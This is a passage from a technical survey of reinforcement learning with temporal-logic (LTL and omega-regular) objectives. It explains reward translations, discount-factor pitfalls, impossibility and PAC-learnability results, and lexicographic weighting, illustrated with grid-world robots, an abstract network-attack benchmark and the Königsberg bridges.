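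Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose that a safe round takes 10 steps and a short one takes 6. The robot decides about the wire once, at the start, and the repair takes no time. It earns a reward of 1 on the first step after each completed round, and the discount factor λ is 0.99. The safe policy is then worth

λ¹⁰ + λ²⁰ + λ³⁰ + … = λ¹⁰ / (1 − λ¹⁰) ≈ 9.5,

and the risky policy is worth

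0.8 · λ⁶ / (1 − λ⁶) ≈ 12.9.

A robot that maximises this reward goes for the repair, even though it then patrols forever with probability only 0.8 instead of 1.

A discount factor nearer 1 would have helped in the earlier choice between a gamble and a long but certain wait, but it doesn't help in the patrol. There, even average reward ranks the policies wrongly, because the reward depends on how often the robot completes a round, while the requirement is only that the rounds never stop. At λ = 0.999 the two policies are worth about 99 and 133. As λ approaches 1, the ratio of the second's value to the first's falls towards the ratio of their average rewards, 0.8/6 to 1/10, or 4/3, but never below it. With these round lengths the robot would accept any risk up to 40%.

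A penalty for breaking down can fix this case, but the right size depends on facts the designer doesn't have. If the robot receives the penalty immediately, the penalty must exceed 17 at λ = 0.99 and 167 at λ = 0.999. If the wire disabled the robot only one time in fifty, the penalty at λ = 0.99 would have to exceed 315, because deterring a rarer accident takes a larger penalty.

The 2014 translation by Sadigh and colleagues has this flaw and another one. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates both with small grid worlds. The second flaw comes from the translation's use of a Rabin automaton, which has a list of pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often. The translation picks one pair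 in advance, penalises transitions in B and rewards transitions in G.

A robot in one corner of a 2 × 2 grid shows why that fails. At each step it can rest or move, and a move takes it to either adjacent cell with equal probability. It must eventually stay forever in one of the two cells next to its starting corner, and it must never enter the diagonally opposite cell. It can do this by moving once and resting wherever it lands. But each Rabin pair covers only one of the two permitted cells, so a robot trained on one pair moves again if it lands in the other cell, and may then enter the forbidden one. It succeeds with probability 2/3.

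Büchi automata remove the second flaw but not the first. They have a single set of accepting transitions, so the designer has no pair to pick. But when Hahn and colleagues rewarded the accepting transitions of a Büchi automaton in another grid world, the policy with the best average reward still took a gamble when it could have been certain to succeed.

### Ending the run at random

The translation that Hahn and colleagues proposed instead pays the agent at most once per run. It has four steps:

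1. Build the product of the MDP with a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton.
2. Add a final state t, which the agent can't leave.
3. Pick a number ζ between 0 and 1. Let every accepting transition lead to t with probability 1 − ζ, and multiply the probabilities of its other destinations by ζ.
4. Pay a reward of 1 for reaching t and nothing for anything else, without discounting.

The expected reward of a policy is now its probability of reaching t. None of the steps requires the transition probabilities. After each accepting transition, the training program draws a random number and ends the run with probability 1 − ζ. (In a task that never ends by itself, this means resetting the robot, which is not always possible.)

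In the patrol, the safe robot is sent to t with probability 1 − ζ after each round. The probability that it is still patrolling after n rounds is ζⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so it reaches t with probability 1. The risky robot reaches t only if it survives the repair, so its probability is 0.8. Neither the lengths of the rounds nor the value of ζ affects this comparison, because the robot gains nothing by reaching t sooner.

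For other problems the value of ζ does matter. Write a for the probability that a given positional policy meets the requirement and p(ζ) for its probability of reaching t. Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions that the policy takes before the run settles in an end component. Hahn and colleagues prove that

a ≤ p(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f.

The first inequality holds because a run that meets the requirement takes infinitely many accepting transitions, so with probability 1 at least one of them leads to t. The second accounts for runs that fail the requirement but still earn the reward. Such a run may take finitely many accepting transitions, and each leads to t with probability 1 − ζ.

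As ζ approaches 1, p(ζ) therefore approaches a. The product has only finitely many positional policies, so there is a gap δ between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once (1 − ζ) · f is smaller than δ for every positional policy, a worse policy can't be as likely to reach t as the best one. This gives the main theorem: for every ζ above some threshold below 1, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching t also maximises the probability of meeting the requirement.

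A variation on the patrol shows what happens when ζ is below the threshold. Suppose the long route is closed, and the only alternative to the repair is a corridor whose floor will hold for exactly 20 rounds and then give way. The repair still leads to t with probability 0.8. The corridor is certain to fail the requirement, but it gives the robot 20 chances to reach t first, so it leads to t with probability 1 − ζ²⁰. At ζ = 0.9 this probability is 0.88, and the robot takes the corridor. At ζ = 0.99 it is 0.18, and the robot chooses the repair. The two probabilities are equal at ζ ≈ 0.923, while the bound in the proof, (1 − ζ) · 20 < 0.8, requires ζ to be above 0.96.

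If some policy meets the requirement with probability 1, every ζ works in theory, because only such a policy can reach t with probability 1. In practice, learning can still fail when ζ is low. Hahn and colleagues tested a 41-state model with two policies. The first takes accepting transitions all along a chain of states but ends up where there are none. The second takes none along its chain but ends up in an accepting end component. With 20,000 training episodes of 80 steps each, Q-learning couldn't distinguish the two at low values of ζ, because both reached t almost every time. The learned policy mixed them and met the requirement with probability 0.5. At higher values of ζ that probability jumped to 1, but the estimate for the first policy reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

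The method worked on all 21 small test models, which included the 5 × 5 grid and a traffic network from Sadigh and colleagues. A model checker with full access to each MDP confirmed the probabilities the learner found.

### Paying earlier

A ζ near 1 makes rewards rare. At ζ = 0.99 the patrol robot completes 100 rounds on average before its first reward, and at ζ = 0.9999 it completes 10,000. To fix this, *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) keeps the random ending but gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not it ends the run.

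This doesn't change which policy is best. A run can enter t only once, and each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, so the probability of reaching t is 1 − ζ times the expected number of accepting transitions. The new expected reward is therefore the old one divided by 1 − ζ. At ζ = 0.99, the safe patrol is worth 100 and the risky one 80.

One can also drop the random ending and give a reward of 1 for the first accepting transition, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third and so on. The expected total is the same. This scheme is much like the one that failed at the start, except that the discount applies once per round instead of once per step, so a slow round doesn't reduce the robot's total reward.

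Bozkurt and colleagues had already used a similar idea in 2019, with two discount factors. In each accepting state, the agent earns 1 − γ_B and discounts later rewards by γ_B. In all other states, it earns nothing and discounts later rewards by γ, which is much closer to 1. They prove that a policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability as γ and γ_B both go to 1, provided that γ_B does so slowly enough for (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) to go to 0. As with ζ, once γ passes some threshold, the policy with the highest value is also the one most likely to meet the requirement.

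The condition on the ratio matters, as the invented patrol shows. With γ_B fixed at 0.99, the two policies have these values:

| γ | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.095 | 0.129 |
| 0.999 | 0.525 | 0.532 |
| 0.9999 | 0.917 | 0.762 |
| 0.99999 | 0.991 | 0.796 |

The first row is the original reward per round on a different scale. Even at γ = 0.999, the risky policy stays slightly ahead. In the last row, which uses the values from Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments, both numbers are close to the true probabilities of 1 and 0.8.

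Hahn and colleagues consider their version simpler because it has one parameter instead of two that depend on each other. But Bozkurt and colleagues discount everywhere for a reason. Without discounting, the value equation for a state in which the agent can wait forever without reward is v = v, which any number satisfies. If Q-learning starts with an estimate of 1 for such a state, the updates never lower it. With γ below 1, the equation becomes v = γv, whose only solution is 0.

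*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows that one can replace a smaller discount factor in some states with a chance of ending the run there. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, that chance is about 1%, so the two-discount scheme is nearly the same as the random ending with ζ = 0.99, plus a very mild discount on every step.

In one test, Bozkurt and colleagues put a robot on a grid of 20 cells. It moved as intended with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. It had to settle in a safe cell without ever entering an unsafe one. The shortest route carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a longer route that almost surely avoids unsafe cells. In a second test, a robot in a nursery had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and fetch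 an adult if it woke the baby. The product for this test had 940 states.

In all these schemes, the threshold for ζ or γ depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. In practice, people pick a large value and hope that it is large enough. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, still names the choice of these parameters as one of two reasons why methods with optimality guarantees are impractical. The other is the number of samples they need, which Shao's algorithm reduces by "counterfactual imagining". Since the learner knows the automaton, it can use one step from the hallway into room A to work out what that step would have done in every other state of the automaton.

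### A barrier for discounted rewards

One might hope for a cleverer translation with no parameter to guess. Alur and colleagues prove two theorems that limit this hope.

The first concerns translations that only add rewards to the MDP and leave the rest unchanged. No discounted reward of this kind works for "eventually b", even if it can depend on the entire history. For any choice of rewards and discount factor, there are transition probabilities under which a policy that is certain to reach b takes so long that a faster policy that might never reach b scores higher.

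The methods above avoid this result by changing the MDP, for instance by adding the final state t, so the second theorem allows such changes. It covers any recipe that constructs a new MDP and a reward from the states, actions, labels and formula, without access to the transition probabilities, and that takes at most one step in the real environment for each step in the new one. Alur and colleagues require the recipe to be *robust*, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is some ε′ > 0 such that every policy within ε′ of the best reward is within ε of the best satisfaction probability. Learners need robustness because they usually find policies that are only nearly optimal. A robust recipe also preserves optimality, since a policy with the best reward is within ε′ of it for every ε′ > 0.

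No robust method converts even the safety requirement "always b" into a discounted reward, so none works for LTL in general. The proof uses two MDPs that are almost identical but have opposite solutions. For example, a robot on a ledge must never fall, and it can either stand still or jump to a wider ledge.

| | Standing still | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | never slips | always falls |
| World 2 | slips with probability δ at each step | lands safely with probability δ, then is safe for good |

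In world 1 the robot should stand still, which keeps it safe with probability 1. In world 2, standing still forever ends in a fall with probability 1, so the best policy is to jump at once, however small the probability δ that the jump works. But jumping at once is certain to fail in world 1.

Suppose that a robust recipe exists. It has no access to the probabilities, so it gives both worlds the same new states, rewards and discount factor, and the two new MDPs also differ by at most δ in their transition probabilities. Such small differences barely change a policy's expected discounted reward, because rewards in the distant future have almost no weight. If δ is small enough, the best policy in the new version of world 2 is therefore nearly the best in the new version of world 1. Translated back to the original worlds, this policy must jump, because jumping is the only solution in world 2.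 But it must also be nearly optimal in world 1, where jumping is fatal, so no robust recipe can exist.

The schemes with ζ or two discount factors are consistent with the theorem. Each contains one recipe for each parameter value, and which values are right depends on the probabilities.

### Average reward with a memory

Average reward gives no preference to the near future, so this proof doesn't apply to it. It works well for "eventually b": a reward machine that gives 1 at every step after the first b gives successful runs an average of 1 and all others 0. But for "infinitely often b", Alur and colleagues show that no reward machine that reads only the labels works in every MDP. For any such machine, there is an MDP where visits to b are so rare that they earn hardly more average reward than never visiting b at all. A policy that is certain to keep making these rare visits then earns less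 than one that visits b constantly but fails altogether with some small probability, as in the patrol example. Alur and colleagues left open whether a reward machine that also knows the MDP's states and actions could succeed.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* constructs a reward machine that works for every ω-regular requirement. The construction is easiest to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The designer can then work out the accepting end components of the product.

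The machine prescribes one action for each state, chosen so that an agent that follows the prescription keeps taking accepting transitions. The earlier table of actions for the corridor world with rooms A and B is one such choice. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step as long as the agent follows the prescription, and 0 forever once it deviates. If the machine instead rewarded every step inside an accepting end component, the robot could collect that reward forever by driving into the left-hand wall of room A, without meeting the requirement.

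A run that follows the prescription from some point on has an average reward of 1, and any other run has 0. The best achievable average reward therefore equals the best satisfaction probability. In the patrol, the safe policy gets 1 and the risky one gets 0.8. A longer round no longer lowers the average reward, because the machine gives reward at each step instead of once per round.

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine has to learn them. It records every transition of the product that the agent has taken so far, and derives the end components and prescribed actions from this record. When the agent deviates from the prescribed actions, the reward stops, but it can resume after the agent discovers a new transition. Because the record may be incomplete, the machine may at first reward the agent for staying in a component that doesn't exist. It can't do so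 forever, because a run that keeps repeating the same actions in the same states eventually reveals all their possible outcomes with probability 1.

This translation is robust in the sense that a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. This is compatible with the theorem about discounted rewards because average reward is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. In the ledge example, an arbitrarily small change turns the policy with the best average reward into the worst.

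The machine can be very large because it needs a separate memory state for every set of transitions that the agent might have seen. The product for the corridor world has six states and 20 possible transitions, which already allows 2²⁰ sets, about a million. If the possible transitions are known in advance, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

The learner still has to maximise an average reward, and existing algorithms with convergence proofs make assumptions about the MDP that this construction violates. For example, they might require that the agent can get from every state to every other, but a memory of past transitions never returns to an earlier state. The paper avoids this problem by solving a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, the learner runs a standard algorithm with discount factor 1 − 1/k to find a policy within 1/k of the best, with failure probability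 at most 1/k².

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. In the remaining rounds, the discount factor approaches 1 and the error approaches 0. Because the product has only finitely many positional policies, after some round the algorithm no longer returns policies that are not optimal for average reward, and every policy it returns is exactly optimal. This settled the question of whether optimal policies for LTL can be learned in the limit by showing that they can, without guessing any parameter.

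### What finitely many samples can guarantee

Learning in the limit guarantees only that the algorithm is right from some round on, and nobody can tell whether that round has come. An engineer who wants to stop training and deploy the robot needs a different guarantee, called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The engineer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must return an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs depends on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

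Discounted rewards allow such guarantees because only a limited stretch of the future matters. If λ = 0.99 and no reward exceeds 1, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds at most about 0.004 to the total.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula allows a PAC guarantee if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run decide whether the run satisfies it. "In room A now and at the next step" (A ∧ X A) is finitary, but "eventually A" and "never touch the wire" are not, and neither is any part of the patrol formula. Alur and colleagues independently proved that PAC guarantees are impossible for safety and reachability requirements.

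An example from Yang and colleagues shows why. An agent starts in state g and must reach state h. It has two actions, both of which usually leave it in g. With a small probability p, one action leads to h and the other leads to a dead end, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It reaches h with probability 1 if it always chooses the right action and with probability 0 if it always chooses the wrong one.

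After N steps, the agent has seen a transition out of g with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million and N is 10,000, that is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the agent has learned nothing and can only guess. A larger N helps for this p, but for any N there is a smaller p that causes the same problem. The requirement "never enter the dead end" has this problem in the same two environments, so safety requirements are no easier than liveness requirements in this respect, even though a violation of a safety requirement shows after finitely many steps.

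One solution is to make the requirement finitary. For that case, Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a simple translation in which the robot receives a reward of 1 after H steps if the run so far satisfies the requirement, and 0 otherwise. For instance, the patrol robot could be required to complete 50 rounds within 1,000 steps. But the deadline then becomes part of the task. If a safe round takes 10 steps, the safe policy meets this requirement. If the owner asked for 150 rounds instead, the robot would have no chance without the repair.

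The other way to restore PAC guarantees is to give the agent extra knowledge about the environment. Suppose the agent knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If it tries an action 1,000 times in g and never leaves, it can be almost certain that the action never leads out of g. If the action could lead out, the probability of staying in g all 1,000 times would be at most 1 in 23,000. Jothimurugan and colleagues list several kinds of knowledge that restore the guarantees, including such a lower bound and a map of which transitions are possible.

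*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses the ε-recurrence time, T, which is roughly the number of steps after which a finite run shows, with high probability, the behaviour that the infinite run will repeat forever. The number of samples its algorithm, ω-PAC, needs is polynomial in T, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because in the example with g and h, T grows without limit as p shrinks. By supplying a value for T, a designer rules out environments in which the important behaviour appears too late to observe. Whether a designer can do this depends on the application. A robot's manufacturer may have a good idea of how long a patrol takes to settle into a routine, but that experience tends not to include a one-in-a-million fault. Experiments with ω-PAC also suggest that it needs fewer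 samples than the proven bound.

Some researchers have changed the objective instead. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a general condition for which objectives allow PAC guarantees. In essence, a run's value must be computable to any desired accuracy from a long enough beginning. The paper calls the schemes with ζ and with two discount factors "LTL-in-the-limit" objectives, proxies that match the LTL formula only in a limit that no one can reach. That is a little harsh, since in any given environment some value below 1 is good enough. But no single value is good enough for all environments, so the criticism holds for a learner that doesn't know its environment.

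*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) builds the discounting into the logic, so that "eventually" counts for less the later the event comes. When all operators share the same discount factor, this logic translates directly into discounted rewards. The discounting also brings back a preference for speed. If each step of delay multiplies the value of "eventually A" by 0.99, reaching room A for certain in 40 steps is worth about 0.67, and reaching it in 6 steps with probability 0.8 is worth about 0.75, so the robot would choose the faster, riskier option.

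## Learning several temporal requirements in strict order

The random ending turns a single requirement into a reward. A designer with several requirements could join them with "and" into one formula, but an agent trained on that formula may take risks the designer would not accept. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) gives an example on a 5 × 6 grid where a robot sometimes slips sideways. The robot has to reach the right-hand side, stay there and keep returning to one particular cell. For safety, it must also never spend two steps in a row in a cell labelled d.

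One route leads through d and always gets the robot across, but with probability 0.2 the robot slips, stays in d for a second step and breaks the safety rule. The other route runs between two traps and never breaks the safety rule, but the robot falls into a trap with probability 0.36. The route through d meets both requirements with probability 0.8 and the route between the traps with probability 0.64, so maximising the probability of satisfying the combined formula selects the route through d. If safety has strict priority, the robot should go between the traps.

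Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives*, give an algorithm that handles any number of requirements in strict order, without requiring safety to come first. In 2023, Hahn and colleagues extended the algorithm to requirements that share a rank, with fixed weights within that rank.

### The tracker and the "cash in" action

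The algorithm converts the ordered requirements into one reward:

1. Translate each requirement into a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton, and run all the automata alongside the MDP.
2. Add a tracker with one bit per automaton. A bit changes from 0 to 1 when its automaton takes an accepting transition, and then stays at 1.
3. Let the agent "cash in" at any step where at least one bit is 1. Cashing in resets every bit to 0. If all the bits are 1, the agent has to cash in.
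4. Give each requirement a weight, with much larger weights for higher priorities. A cash-in is worth the sum of the weights of the bits that were 1.
5. After each cash-in, end the run with probability 1 − ζ and pay the agent what the cash-in was worth. Otherwise the run continues and the agent receives nothing.

Suppose the patrol robot's first priority is to avoid the wire, with weight 10, and its second is to keep visiting the four rooms, with weight 1. The automaton for the wire takes an accepting transition at every step until the robot touches the wire, so its bit becomes 1 almost at once. The patrol bit becomes 1 only when the robot completes a round. If the robot waits for both bits, every cash-in is worth 11. It cashes in repeatedly, so the run eventually ends with probability 1 and the robot receives 11. If it instead parks in room A forever, it receives 10.

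A simpler design without the tracker would discourage the robot from patrolling. In this design, each accepting transition would end the run with probability 1 − ζ and give its own weight as the reward. In a round of 10 steps, the wire automaton takes 10 accepting transitions and the patrol automaton takes one. For ζ close to 1, the patrolling robot would then receive about (10 · 10 + 1)/11, or 9.2, on average. The parked robot would still receive 10, so meeting the second requirement would lower the robot's reward, and the best policy would be never to patrol.

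With the tracker, a robot that has settled in an end component does best by waiting to cash in until every bit that can become 1 there is 1. Waiting doesn't reduce the expected reward, because the chance of a random ending depends on the number of cash-ins, not on the steps between them. Hahn and colleagues use this to prove that, for any positive weights and any ζ close enough to 1, a policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities. Some positional policy on the enlarged product achieves this maximum.

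### Why the agent needs weights

It is hard to avoid weights by estimating each requirement's satisfaction probability separately and comparing policies on the second requirement only when they tie on the first. Policies with equal true probabilities on the first requirement will almost never have equal estimates, so the algorithm would almost never detect the tie.

One source of error is the random ending, which overestimates satisfaction probabilities when ζ is below 1. The largest such error, ε, is at most (1 − ζ) · E, where E is the largest expected number of accepting transitions that any positional policy takes before settling in an end component.

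Suppose two routes both meet the first requirement with probability 0.8. Runs that fail take one accepting transition before failing on the northern route and none on the southern route. At ζ = 0.99, the estimates are 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.01 = 0.802 for the northern route and 0.8 for the southern one. If the southern route always meets the second requirement and the northern one never does, the southern route is better, but a requirement-by-requirement comparison picks the northern one because its estimate for the first requirement is 0.002 higher. Raising ζ to 0.9999 shrinks the difference to 0.00002, but the comparison still picks the northern route. Random variation in the training data can cause the same error.

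A weighted sum tolerates such errors. With weights of 10 and 1, the northern route scores 8.02 and the southern route 9.

### How large the weights must be

The weights still have to be large enough that no gain on lower requirements can make up for a real loss on a higher one. Hahn and colleagues write p_min for the smallest nonzero difference between any two positional policies in their probability of meeting the same requirement. For k requirements in order of priority, their rule sets the last weight f_k to 1 and chooses the others so that

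f_i ≥ (1 + 1/p_min) · f_(i+1).

To see why this works, take two positional policies, and let i be the highest-ranked requirement on which they differ. The better policy leads by at least p_min on requirement i, which is worth at least p_min · f_i. On each lower requirement j, it can fall behind by at most 1 in probability, which costs at most f_j. Its overall lead is therefore at least

p_min · f_i − (f_(i+1) + f_(i+2) + … + f_k).

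By the weight rule, p_min · f_i is at least p_min · f_(i+1) + f_(i+1). The second of these terms pays for the possible loss on requirement i + 1, and what remains is

p_min · f_(i+1) − (f_(i+2) + … + f_k).

This is the same expression one level down. Repeating the step until no lower requirements are left gives a lead of at least p_min · f_k = p_min.

The lead also has to survive the errors from the random ending. These can raise the worse policy's score by at most ε times the sum of all the weights, so the second condition is

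ε · (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_k) < p_min.

For three requirements and p_min = 0.25, the rule gives weights of 25, 5 and 1, and ε has to be below 0.25/31, or about 0.008.

The weights only have to make the right policy optimal in one particular environment, so the proof doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's result that a single reward cannot rank all policies in lexicographic order. A full ranking would have to include policies that randomise, and their probabilities of satisfying a requirement can be arbitrarily close, so there is no smallest difference among them. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a geometric version of the obstacle: no map from a lexicographically ordered square to a line preserves the order.

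### Working through the 4 × 7 grid

The robot on the 4 × 7 grid illustrates the effect of the weights. Each of its moves covers one or two fields with equal probability. Its priorities are again patrol (fields 1 and 2, or fields 3 and 4), then safety, then charging.

The robot can go left or right, and the left route crosses a barrier of dangerous fields. A two-field move jumps over the barrier and a one-field move lands on it, so the robot stays out of danger with probability 0.5. Once across, it is certain to be able to patrol and charge.

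To go right, the robot first climbs to the top row. A two-field move then takes it safely across. After a one-field move, it has to move right again, and a two-field move then ends in a dangerous field. The robot therefore enters a dangerous field with probability 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. It can always patrol, but because every route to a charger is risky, it charges only after entering a dangerous field.

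The probabilities for patrol, safety and charging are (1, 0.5, 1) on the left and (1, 0.75, 0.25) on the right, so strict priority favours the right. With weights f², f and 1, the scores are

left: f² + 0.5f + 1
right: f² + 0.75f + 0.25.

The right leads by 0.25f − 0.75, which is positive only if f exceeds 3.

| f | Left | Right | Right's lead, as a share of its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | −25% |
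| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 28.5 | 29 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 411 | 415.25 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10,051 | 10,075.25 | 0.2% |

If 0.25 were the smallest difference between any two policies, the weight rule would require f to be at least 5. A smaller f would be enough for these two routes, because the rule allows for a complete loss on the lower requirement, while the right-hand route reduces the probability of charging by only 0.75.

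The last column shows that very large weights make the better route harder to identify. Both routes are certain to meet the top requirement, so its weight adds the same large amount to both scores. The difference between the scores becomes a smaller share of the total, and a learner has to estimate the scores more precisely to find the better route.

Discounting makes this worse. Q-learning's convergence proof requires a discount factor γ below 1, and Hahn and colleagues advise setting it much closer to 1 than ζ, for example at 1 − (1 − ζ)². Their experiments used γ = 0.999, with ζ = 0.9 for the robot that puts patrol first on this grid. At ζ = 0.9, a run lasts ten cash-ins on average. If each round on the right took one step longer than a round on the left, the reward would arrive about ten steps later and lose about 1% of its value, which would cancel nearly all of the right's lead at f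 = 20.

Now suppose safety comes first, patrol second and charging third. The robot still climbs to the top row and tries to cross to the right. If its first move covers two fields, it gets across and patrols fields 3 and 4 forever. If the move covers only one field, the only safe action left is to drive north into the wall, so the robot does that forever and stays where it is. It is certain to avoid danger, but it patrols with probability only 0.5 and never charges.

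Compared with the patrol-first policy, the safe policy raises the probability of safety by 0.25 and lowers the probability of patrol by 0.5. With weights of f² for safety, f for patrol and 1 for charging, the safe policy scores f² + 0.5f and the patrol-first policy scores 0.75f² + f + 0.25. The safe policy scores higher if f is above about 2.4.

### What the experiments found

The algorithm runs in the tool Mungojerrie (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021). Mungojerrie reads a model of the environment and an automaton for each requirement, but hides the model's probabilities from the learning agent. After training, it fixes the learned policy, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process with no choices. A model checker then computes the exact probability that this chain meets each requirement.

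The case studies used Q-learning. The table lists the learned probabilities in order of priority.

| Case study | First priority | States in MDP | States in product | Learned probabilities | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 4 × 4 | patrol | 16 | 1,024 | 1, 0, 1 | 6.4 |
| Robot, 4 × 4 | safety | 16 | 1,024 | 1, 0, 1 | 2.0 |
| Robot, 5 × 5 | patrol | 25 | 1,600 | 1, 1, 1 | 12.5 |
| Robot, 4 × 7 | patrol | 28 | 3,584 | 1, 0.75, 0.25 | 23.2 |
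| Robot, 4 × 7 | safety | 28 | 3,584 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 10.6 |
| Virus | far nodes | 809 | 58,248 | 1, 0 | 41.4 |
| Virus | barrier | 809 | 58,248 | 1, 0.25 | 192.0 |
| Drone | restricted zones | 11,448 | 732,672 | 1, 1 | 93.6 |
| Seven bridges | none | 19 | 5,318,784 | six of seven met | 3.6 |

On the 4 × 4 grid, the robot has to visit four numbered fields repeatedly, but any attempt to do so eventually takes it into danger. Whichever requirement comes second is therefore met with probability 0. The 5 × 5 grid has enough room for the robot to meet all three requirements.

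In the virus study, the agent is an attacker trying to infect nodes of a computer network. Each attack on a node gets past the firewall with probability 0.5, and then infects the node with probability 0.5. The first requirement is to infect a far node and, if a particular neighbour isn't already infected, to infect that neighbour within two steps. The second is to infect a different node without touching two nodes that form a barrier. If the first requirement has priority, the best policy crosses the barrier and so always fails the second. If the second has priority, the attacker avoids the barrier, and the probability of meeting the first requirement falls from 1 to 0.25. This second order was the hardest problem in the set and took 700,000 training episodes. The agent had to discover a long sequence of actions, and the two requirements interfered with each other during learning.

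The drone has to stay out of restricted zones and visit three waypoints, and it learned to do both with certainty. In the bridges study, the agent walks through Königsberg and has one requirement for each of the seven bridges, to cross it exactly once. Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that no walk can meet all seven requirements. Hahn and colleagues weighted the requirements equally, so the best policy meets as many as possible. The agent found a walk that meets six, which is the maximum.

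In the bridges example, each requirement multiplies the number of states in the product by six, because its automaton has three states and its bit has two values. With seven requirements, 19 states become more than five million. Learning still took under four seconds, because the agent stores only the states it visits. Across the studies, running time depended less on the number of states than on how hard the right policy was to find.

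In the version of the 4 × 7 grid where safety and charging share second priority, Hahn and colleagues weighted patrol at 20 and the other two at 1 each, and the agent learned to go left. The 2023 paper also added an example in which a spotlight has to stay on the border of a grid and keep hitting a randomly moving object. This was the largest MDP in the set, with 41,472 states, but many policies meet both requirements, and the agent learned one in 97 seconds.

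Every run took less than four minutes and less than a gigabyte of memory. But Hahn and colleagues tuned the settings by hand for each problem, including the weights, ζ, the learning rate and the number of episodes. On the two smaller grids they also started training episodes at random positions, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical for a physical robot. The method doesn't protect the agent during training, so an agent that ends up avoiding danger with certainty may have entered it thousands of times while learning.

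The choice of automaton can matter as much as these settings. The *Mungojerrie* paper compares two automata for the requirement that either x holds forever from some point on or y holds infinitely often. One automaton lets the agent commit too early to the guess that x will hold forever, and the other is more forgiving. After 2,000 training episodes on a model with 108 decision points, the agent reliably learned a policy that succeeds with probability 1 when using the forgiving automaton, but usually learned one that succeeds with probability 0.5 when using the other.

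### Choosing weights without knowing p_min

The weight rule depends on p_min, which depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. If the weights are too small, the priority is no longer strict. For example, a robot might be able to patrol only by risking, with probability q, wrecking itself on the wire. At f = 10, the default ratio in the experiments, staying put scores 10 and patrolling scores 11 · (1 − q). The robot therefore patrols whenever q is below 1/11, or about 9%, although the designer ranked avoiding the wire strictly first. At f = 20, it patrols whenever q is below 4.8%. To stop it from taking a one-in-a-thousand risk, f would have to be at least 999.

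A designer could choose very large weights to be safe, but the weights grow geometrically with the number of levels. If p_min is 0.01, each weight must be 101 times the next. Three levels then need weights of 10,201, 101 and 1, and seven levels need a top weight of about a trillion. The second condition becomes stricter at the same rate. With three levels, ε must be below about one in a million. If some policy takes even one accepting transition on average before it settles, the bound on ε is small enough only when ζ is within a millionth of 1. The agent would then cash in about a million times, on average, before it received its first reward.

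Theory offers little help in guessing p_min. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, prove a lower bound on how much two positional policies can differ in their probability of reaching a target, if they differ at all. The bound is

(2D)^(−2·|A|·|S|) · 2^(−2·|S|),

where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states, and D is a number by which one can multiply the probabilities of any one action to get whole numbers. (More exactly, D is the largest such multiplier that any action needs.) For the 28 fields of the 4 × 7 grid, with four actions and D = 2, the bound is 2^(−504). A weight based on it would have more than 150 digits, even before the automata and the tracker enlarge the state space.

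Chang and Bansal (2026) therefore object in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* that nobody can certify a fixed parameter setting for this family of reward translations in advance. Their algorithm needs no such parameter, but it handles only reaching a target in MDPs where the agent cannot postpone the end of a run forever.

Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs rely heavily on well-chosen parameters, but they say the method was robust in practice because it learned correct policies reliably and quickly. The 4 × 7 grid experiment supports them, since the agent learned the right policy even though the experiment was far outside the range that the proof covers. At f = 20 the three weights add up to 421, so ε would have to be below 0.0006 even if p_min were as large as 0.25. With ζ = 0.9, the bound on ε is at least 0.1, because a robot can easily collect a reward once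 before it settles.

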